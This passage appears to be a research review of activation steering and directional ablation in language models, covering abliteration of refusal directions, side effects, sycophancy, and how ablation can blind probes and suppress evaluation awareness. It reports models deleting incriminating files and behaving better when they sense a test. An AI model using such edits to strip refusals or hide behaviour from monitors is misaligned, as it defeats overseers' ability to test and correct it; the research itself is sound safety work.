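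Average divergence on neutral text can miss a serious change. If one prompt in 50 has a divergence of 5 and the others have none, the average is only 0.1. Neutral text also gives a model few chances to flatter a user or refuse a request, so changes in those behaviors may not show up. Harmless rewording, meanwhile, raises the divergence. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, ablating a random direction altered most replies but not how often the model asked a question.

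Testing unrelated behaviours directly avoids these problems, but researchers do it less often. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, observes that researchers usually raise the steering strength while scoring fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept. These scores don't cover other concepts. Direct tests can also miss changes, because they cover only behaviours that the researchers thought to list and that the prompts can elicit.

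With any measure, applying the edit to a model that lacks the targeted property helps show what else the edit changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) did this with directions for 54 artificial language impairments. Removing each direction from the unimpaired model changed all 54 answers and made 20 of them fail a fluency check.

### Stock calls after the removal of refusals

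Deleting a model's refusal direction from its weights is popularly called abliteration, and people share many models edited this way. In July, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether the edit changes anything besides refusals by having models predict whether a share would rise or fall the next week, a task unrelated to refusal.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall. It also gave a time horizon, its reasons, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five answers per company each week, for a total of 21,600 answers across four models.

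The four models were Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), and a version of each edited by the publisher huihui-ai. All four received identical prompts, and Fafuła reran one model after finding a formatting fault. Weekly share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference between a model and its edited version should reflect inclination rather than skill. The original models never refused the task in 10,800 calls, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

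The table shows how the edited versions differed from the originals.

| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
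| Share of calls with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered the prediction in advance, and the 95% confidence intervals, based on resampling whole weeks, are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The Polish market rose during the period, but both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when it fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

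The models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Neither shift affected how consistently the models decided. In all four cases, only 5–9% of repeated answers differed from the majority call or otherwise flipped.

A general loss of ability probably does not explain these changes. Every answer was in the required format, and the edited Qwen followed the instructions as well as the original despite its large shifts. However, the edited Gemma named a concrete event that would change its answer in 85% of answers, down from 95%. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares.

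The result for words of doubt is weaker. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of words before the run but did so afterwards, and the result depends on which words are included. If concessions count as doubt, the edited Gemma expresses slightly more doubt than the original, while the edited Qwen still expresses less. Fafuła could hardly test another registered prediction, that the edited models would state very low confidence less often, because almost no answers from any version fell below the chosen threshold.

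The study also covers only one task, in Polish, with one role and one publisher's edits. The publisher has not fully described its procedure, so it may have edited one model more strongly than the other, which could explain some of the difference between them. More importantly, the study did not include a model with a *random* direction removed, so it shows that these edited models decide differently, but not that removing the refusal direction in particular is responsible. Fafuła suggests measuring how much each model's refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution, which could explain why confidence rose in one model and fell in the other.

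### Entangled behaviours

Siu and colleagues looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviour, using a benchmark of 18 datasets on nine topics, including bias, flattery, reasoning and moral judgment. They tried to suppress refusals, false statements and bias in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two of their five methods were forms of directional ablation, and the other three added a vector.

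They call unintended changes entanglement and measure it as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\big(y_d' - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after the edit, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target topic. The formula counts improvements as well as losses. It also gives the same value, 10 points, whether all of 16 datasets change by 10 points or one changes by 40, so the individual scores matter too.

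Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% for every target. Social behaviours and moral or political judgments changed most, by over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, so reasoning tests alone would have made the edits look nearly harmless.

Suppressing refusals made the models flatter users more and do more to prolong conversations. Its effect on moral judgment and openly expressed bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. Steering against false statements moved political answers up to 28% to the left in one model and up to 25% to the right in another. The stock study also found opposite effects in different models, so the absence of side effects in one model is weak evidence that another will have none.

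The benchmark includes two ways to limit this damage. The KL filter described above keeps only settings that barely change the model's replies to ordinary instructions. Without it, edits against refusals and false statements had a stronger effect, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second method, conditional steering, applies the edit only to prompts whose hidden states resemble those of prompts on the target topic. For refusals, it matched the effect of unfiltered edits while keeping entanglement close to the level seen with the filter. It worked poorly for bias because questions about bias resemble ordinary ones, so the edit was applied too often.

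Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped the connections in more detail. They steered each of three models along about 50 mean-difference directions for behaviours such as conciseness and initiative. A language model scored every reply for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They used 96 prompts, ranging from broken code to angry complaints, to give each behaviour a chance to appear.

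Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested were connected, or 22–33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make the models either more elaborate in general, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse.

Overlap between directions explains little of the variation in side effects. In held-out tests, raw cosine similarity accounted for at most 19% of it, and the best alternative similarity measure for 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

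Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by following the direction through the model. They fitted a linear map $W$ from the layer where they steered to a later layer, using ordinary unsteered text, and trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of direction $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$(W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

For the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less accurate about the size of the effects, which depended mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general. It is too rough to replace testing, but it can help decide which behaviours to test.

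### Refusals as a side effect

A chatbot's refusals are worth checking separately, because changing an unrelated trait can weaken them or trigger them on harmless requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by steering them along directions for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. None of these traits was chosen for a link with refusal.

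The share of plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests were worded to get around refusals, the share answered rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others. Steering Qwen models towards one trait also made them refuse many more harmless requests, while steering them towards self-awareness made them refuse fewer.

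In the five larger models, overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect well. For one kind of wording, a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variation in the effect between traits in these models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ong and colleagues, who found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusals. The results of Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, fall between the two. Across 1,176 measurements on seven behaviours, including refusal, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effect, but only 0.04 when the signs were ignored. The audit used clearly harmful requests designed to test refusals, while Ong and colleagues averaged over many kinds of prompt. Similarity may therefore help predict effects on refusal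 in large enough models, but a low similarity does not prove that a direction is safe.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. The average change in refusals shrank by 15–25% in the larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the overlap causes some of the effect, but most of it remained. They point out that refusal may involve several directions, and that later layers can rebuild what the edit removed.

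In August 2026 two members of the team, Li and Kasneci, reported a much better result in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They trained a direction to remove from the steering vector, rather than assuming that the known refusal direction was the right one. They designed the training to restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the vector's intended effect and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, averaged over three traits and seven ways of wording the requests.

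| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction taken out | Trained direction taken out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed, but Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was up to about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vectors. The correction also worked for kinds of wording not included in training.

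In a test with one trait in Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered the share of harmful answers slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety is largely separable from the intended effect, and their results do show that a vector can have nearly the same effect with much less harm. However, the training rewards more refusal than the unsteered model shows, and both Qwen models ended up answering fewer harmful requests than they did without steering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an added tendency to refuse that offsets the damage. The training aims also conflict. In a test on Llama, dropping the limits on lost effect and extra refusals raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by about 50 percentage points. These results all concern vectors that researchers add, and nobody has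 shown that the same correction works for an ablation.

### Behaviour against capability

In November 2026, Raj asked how much steering can change a model's behaviour if the loss of capability must stay within a fixed limit. The study covers seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the steering strengths that most increased and most reduced the behaviour while keeping the loss on three tests of knowledge and common sense within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj calls the largest effects possible at these limits the behaviour–capability frontier.

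The budget applied to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so a setting with a small measured loss could still exceed it if the data were too noisy to rule out a larger loss. Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

| Permitted loss | Settings with any steering, of 56 | Settings that passed on new questions |
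|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so almost all the failures concerned capability. Some of those failures may be due to sampling error. If steering corrects 2.5% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2.5% wrong, accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy is about one point below zero.

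A budget protects only the abilities it covers. With the 3-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the budget. That estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 problems per condition, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles, and it rose more with stronger steering.

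A better method might avoid some of this damage. *CANS* (2026) makes preserving capabilities part of calculating the edit, instead of checking for losses afterwards. But in October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They found that no steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. The comparison covered fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and refusals. Methods that train the vector on its effects generally did better than those that compute it from hidden states alone, like the mean difference.

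The side effects also tended to be worse on unfamiliar prompts. With English prompts, the mean difference raised the presence of the target concept in Gemma 2 2B by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered fluency by 0.26. With prompts in four other languages, the gain was still 0.31, but fluency fell by 0.58. An instruction in the prompt raised the concept's presence by about 1 in both settings, with almost no loss of fluency. These tests added concepts rather than removing them, and a prompt can't erase a property from the hidden states. But the results are a reason for a newspaper that only wants neutral summaries of film reviews to try a plain instruction first.

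## How reliable is suppression across prompts, models and measurements?

An edit that suppresses a property on average may do nothing on some prompts and strengthen the property on others. Whether it seems to work also depends on the model, the software and the way the answers are graded.

### Prompts that respond the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effect of steering varies between prompts, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions and personality. They added each set's mean-difference vector to the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the trait. If the vector works, this preference rises steadily with strength, so they measured success by the slope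 of preference against strength.

The slopes varied widely even within one set of questions. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning that subtracting the vector made the trait more likely instead of suppressing it.

The answer format caused some of this variation. In the examples, the answer showing the trait was labelled A as often as B, but many vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter differed between sets. Balancing the labels therefore does not remove this bias. In other sets, the answer format explained little of the variation.

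Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they carried over best when the model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This is a problem for suppression, which matters most on prompts that bring out unusual behaviour. Raj found a similar loss when testing directions for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, on a new topic. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, but in the nine conditions with a clear effect on the original topic, a median of only 46.5% of that effect remained.

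### Warning signs in the training examples

Joschka Braun looked for ways to predict these failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted online in February 2026. Braun steered Llama 2 7B on 36 of the question sets. About a third of the answers moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

Two properties of the training examples predicted which sets would respond well. One was the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The other was the separation of the two classes along the mean difference,

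$$d' = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(v_1 + v_0)/2}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average projections of the two classes and $v_1$ and $v_0$ are their variances. Sets with higher values had larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

When the pairs' differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. In the most steerable sets, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, and in the least steerable sets it was more than four times as long. If all the pairs' differences have the same length, their average cosine with the mean difference is about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. Braun tested only added vectors, but how well the pairs align also affects ablation. By the $1 - c^2$ formula, ablating the mean difference leaves 75% of the squared length of a pair's difference when the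 cosine is 0.5, and 94% when it is 0.25.

Braun tried seven formats for the examples, with and without instructions and sample answers, and none was consistently better than the others. Two formats could give vectors for the same behaviour with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

The choice of layer may be another reason for the failures. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly varied between behaviours, so both they and Braun and colleagues steered Llama at layer 13 for every behaviour. But *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layers depend strongly on the concept, and that steering tends to work well at layers where the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. Some behaviours that seem impossible to steer at layer 13 might therefore be steerable at another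 layer. A fixed strength can also be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, so *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses hidden states to predict whether steering will succeed before the model finishes its answer.

### Models that abandon correct answers

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil tested ablation on a common form of sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They studied eight chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and published their hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data.

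Each model answered general-knowledge questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected by doubting the answer, citing an authority, expressing disappointment or saying that other people disagreed. Each kind of objection had five wordings. The model answered again, and a language model graded the new answer. Aamir and Bin Adil call it a flip when the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a hold when it keeps the correct answer.

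The direction was estimated from questions that had produced both flips and holds. It was the difference between the average hidden states for flips and holds within each question, averaged across questions. Comparing within questions keeps the direction from simply separating easy questions from hard ones. Each test used a single question and a direction re-estimated without that question.

A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold based on shuffled labels. In a check on the method, the same procedure distinguished conversations with an objection from those without one perfectly in all eight models.

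They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and tested them on questions that had not been used to estimate it. The table gives the change in the flip rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | AUROC | Passed | Change in flips after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | no | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
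| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | yes | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | no | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | no | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction by this standard. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablation lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, so nearly three quarters of the flips remained. Ablation did not make the model more likely to withdraw its answer without giving another, so the drop in flips came mostly from the model keeping its correct answers.

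Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes the test predicts whether removing it will change behaviour, but their three ablations are weak evidence for this. The confidence interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes −4.8, so its failed direction could have had as large an effect as the successful one. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because its interval excludes an effect of that size. They also planned an ablation in Qwen2.5 14B, where their conclusion implies no effect, but postponed it because of a spending limit.

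The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question received each kind of objection only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. To check this, the researchers estimated a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, which suggests that they share something beyond the wording, though in some cases not much.

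The ablation results also cover only questions that the model first answered correctly. In Qwen2.5 7B without ablation, objections turned 18.3% of correct answers into wrong ones and 19.4% of wrong answers into correct ones. An ablation that made the model more stubborn would reduce flips, but it would also prevent useful corrections. The experiment cannot show whether ablation made the model more stubborn or better at recognising bad objections.

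### Testing a direction before relying on it

Statistical significance is not enough to show that a direction controls a behavior. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the candidate direction for giving in to objections had an AUROC of 0.632, well above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, but ablating it had no clear effect. All the models except the smallest had a signal above the shuffled-label threshold.

A pass mark set in advance can rule out weak directions with little effort, but passing it is not enough, since Llama's direction passed and ablating it had no effect. A layer where a probe is very accurate can still be a poor place to intervene, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness at a late layer of Llama. There is also no reason to think that 0.70 is the right threshold for other behaviours. Anyone who plans to rely on a direction should therefore test it by ablating it in the model they will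 use, on prompts that were not used to choose it.

Those prompts should vary in wording. Aamir and Bin Adil found a large difference between emotional and simple objections in Llama 3.2 1B in an earlier study that used only one sentence for each kind. With five wordings of each, the difference disappeared. The model changed its answer to 30 questions only after the emotional objection and to 35 only after the simple one. Simple objections did more damage in Qwen2.5 7B, and emotional ones did more in Llama 3.1 8B, so a test with one kind of objection could make either model look more robust than it is.

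### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five seemingly technical choices that affected their results, starting with numerical precision. Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared two 16-bit formats with 32-bit arithmetic, the labels matched in only 88.4% and 89.6% of conversations. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, but an effect of 4.8 points is small enough to make this a serious concern. Aamir and Bin Adil used 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

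The result can also depend on how giving in is defined. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, simple objections caused more flips than emotional ones. When withdrawn answers were also counted, emotional objections had the larger effect, but this reversed difference was not statistically significant.

The third hazard was that some of the new wordings no longer asked the model to reconsider. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. Apparent withdrawals occurred in 0.9% of conversations with the original wordings and in 25–30% with three of the new ones. Depending on the model, 50–99% of all apparent withdrawals were really responses to the premise of the objection.

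The software used to run the model can also affect results. Ablation needs a program that can alter hidden states while the model generates text. In such a program, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in standard software. This happened equally often with and without ablation, so the comparison between the two is fair, but the model was not behaving normally in either case. Formatting errors can cause similar problems. An error in the chat template forced a rerun of the stock-call study.

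The fifth concerns searches over many candidates. The researchers also looked for the signal in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each head, they set a threshold at the average shuffled-label score plus two standard deviations. Occasional extreme scores from shuffled labels can make this threshold too high. The best of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.840. With shuffled labels, the highest score among all the heads exceeded 0.821 only 5% of the time. The best head passed that comparison but failed its own threshold of 0.924. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend using only the comparison with the highest shuffled score.

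The grading adds further uncertainty. The language model used as the grader agreed with one of the authors on 81% of 200 sampled conversations, all from two of the smaller models.

### Ablation or a plain instruction?

The obvious alternative to editing hidden states is to ask the model to avoid the property. *AxBench* compared prompting with steering on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating lowers it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.27.

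In tests of how well each method adds a concept, prompting scored 0.894 on average and the mean difference scored 0.239, although the mean difference was slightly better than a prompted model at detecting the concepts. The tests did not measure suppression, and an instruction not to mention something may fail in ways that an instruction to mention it does not.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested both tasks. Their method, RePS, trains a vector $w$ on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added, training favours the reply with the concept. It favours the other reply after the edit

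$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\, h \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which is directional ablation applied only when the component along $w$ is positive.

The suppression test used user requests rewritten to encourage the concept. The trained vector was then subtracted, or the model was told to avoid the concept. Responses were scored as in *AxBench*, except that the concept's absence was rewarded. The table compares an instruction with vectors trained in two ways. The standard way only makes replies containing the concept more likely.

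| Model | Layer | Instruction | Vector, standard training | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

The instruction gave better suppression than the vectors in every case. RePS closed about 30% of the gap between standard training and the instruction in the two larger models, and none of it in the smaller ones. But when users tried to talk the model out of its instructions, the vectors gave better suppression than the instruction at one or more of the tested layers in each model. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to such attempts because they follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore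 earlier ones.

Later comparisons mostly concern adding or strengthening a property, and their results are more mixed. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers personality, sentiment and language, steering can match prompting on the broadest goals but falls behind as the goals become more specific. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts the strength at every token to imitate the effect of a prompt. This method compares well with prompting on *AxBench* but not on more complex instructions. Xenos and colleagues' method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they tested, but prompting remained best on *AxBench*.

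Editing hidden states makes most sense when users may try to override an instruction, or when an experiment tests whether a model *uses* a direction.

### Controls for a sound experiment

The table lists the main controls for a suppression experiment and the mistaken conclusion that each helps rule out.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measure the behaviour before the edit | A null result because there was nothing to suppress |
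| Look for a direction that certainly exists | A method that cannot find real directions |
| Ablate random directions, with edits of equal size or equal side effects | General disruption of the model |
| Estimate directions from shuffled labels | An effect of the texts or the estimator |
| Add the direction as well as removing it | A change that any disturbance would cause |
| Fix all settings, then test new prompts and wordings | Lucky settings and reliance on particular phrases |
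| Include cases where the behaviour is appropriate | A broader change, such as general stubbornness |
| Use the same precision and software with and without the edit | Numerical and software artefacts |
| Let the model write freely, and check the grader against people | Effects limited to multiple choice, and grading errors |
| Try a plain instruction | An advantage over prompting that does not exist |

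Outperforming random directions shows that a direction matters, but it doesn't rule out that many other directions would work nearly as well. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a direction that makes Qwen3 14B less likely to accept a user's false claims. They compared it with 320 random directions, each scaled to cause the same change in the model's predictions on neutral text. None matched its effect, but on average they achieved 26.5% of it. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the original achieved 73% of the original's effect.

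The shuffled-label control has a subtler problem. Luo and colleagues kept each pair of examples but randomly swapped which member counted as positive. A quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and four of the 320 had a larger effect. The spread of these cosines is approximately

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the mean difference scaled to length one. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't automatically help. $A$ is also high when the pairs agree closely, which is when Braun found steering most reliable. For the behaviours that are easiest to steer, shuffled directions will therefore often lie close to the real one or point the opposite way.

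This may explain why a shuffled-label direction had such a large effect in the tool-calling study. It also makes an average over many shuffles misleading, because directions that point opposite ways cancel out. In Raj's experiments, shuffled directions had almost no effect on average, but that alone doesn't show each one was weak. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the cosines with the result.

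Luo and colleagues also tested their directions on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, using two models and two ways of scoring the answers. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This suggests that the model had become more inclined to disagree rather than better at judging claims. The pushback ablation should be tested in the same way.

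Results from multiple-choice questions may also fail to carry over to ordinary writing. Raj had a language model rate free-text answers from 0 to 4 for sycophancy, refusal and made-up information. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered the average sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and subtracting the refusal direction lowered the average refusal rating from 2.62 to 2.25. But the average rating for made-up information rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the direction. Raj did not check these ratings against human judgments. When Luo and colleagues checked their own automatic grader against human judgments, it scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement, below the 0.80 they had required.

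A negative result needs to be checked, because the test may be too weak. Luo and colleagues recommend running the test on artificial directions with a known similarity to the target, and reporting how similar a direction must be for the test to detect it.

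## What do these interventions mean for people who test and monitor models?

People who test a model before release, or monitor it afterwards, rely mostly on what it writes and on its hidden states. Removing a direction changes both, which gives testers a new tool but can also make a property seem absent when the model still has it.

### Does silence show absence?

Ablating a direction makes any probe along it read zero for every text, so a zero reading confirms only that the edit ran. If the developer was using the probe to monitor the model, it no longer works for that purpose.

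Output that shows no sign of a behavior is also inconclusive. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports how open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answer politically sensitive questions about China. In the Qwen family, refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell to zero in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the score for slanted answers rose to its maximum. Someone who counted only refusals would have thought the newest models had stopped censoring.

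Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether a concept missing from a model's text is also missing from its hidden states. The test appears in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. The concept was evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model distinguishes a test from real use. Researchers subtracted a direction for it during a contrived scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, and the model almost stopped writing that it might be in a test. The researchers then fed the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each response to an activation oracle, a tool that describes hidden states in words. Its descriptions showed much less evaluation awareness than without the edit, but still at a fairly high rate.

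The remaining level of awareness is hard to estimate because a response counted as aware if any one of its 50 oracle descriptions suggested awareness. If each description had an independent 2% chance of wrongly suggesting it, about 64% of responses would count as aware even if none were. The drop in awareness is therefore more informative than the level that remained.

An independent check must not rely on the removed direction. Assessors can train new linear and nonlinear probes on the hidden states at the edited layer and at every later layer, where the model may have rebuilt the property. They can also use a probe transferred from another model as a further check, since probes usually transfer better than steering vectors.

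A different type of tool for reading hidden states also helps, especially if assessors know how often it raises false alarms. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used one that puts hidden states into words. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of coding work inside the company, only seven showed evaluation awareness. That suggests false alarms are rare on ordinary work, though Anthropic warns that they could be more common in real high-stakes settings. A mean-difference probe for the same property agreed only weakly with this tool, so Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged.

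None of these readers shows whether the model still *uses* the property. Testing that requires a controlled change to the input, as in the essay-grading example.

### What Anthropic learned by suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can detect this awareness in hidden states. Evaluators can therefore try to suppress the awareness and see how the model behaves.

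Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment with 14 directions. Ten were dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, for concepts such as fictional content or living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an assistant in a simulated test and one describing an assistant talking to a user. In each run, researchers subtracted one direction at every token and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence, in scenarios where the model could misbehave.

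| Test | Responses that mention a test, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypot" scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The upper figure of 8–9% comes from the most effective of the 14 directions. Most of the others gave 0% or 1–5%. Subtracting ten random dictionary entries produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that not just any disturbance causes the effect. But Anthropic matched the length of the random entries only to the other dictionary entries, not to the four directions from prompt pairs. The sample is also too small to show that the edited model behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypot scenarios, since eight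 cases in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

In one scenario, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With test awareness suppressed, it deleted them. Anthropic sees this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness had influenced the original response. However, the edited model did not write out any reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for its misaligned responses. The edit may instead have degraded its reasoning, or made it take every action the scenario offered.

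Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Suppressing this awareness had a stronger effect on an earlier version from the same training run, which suggests that later training also improved the behaviour in ways that do not depend on awareness.

Results for later models varied. In Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. Blackmail, research sabotage, deception and sycophancy stayed near zero. Suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal did not significantly change scores on two biology tasks, so the tests showed no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

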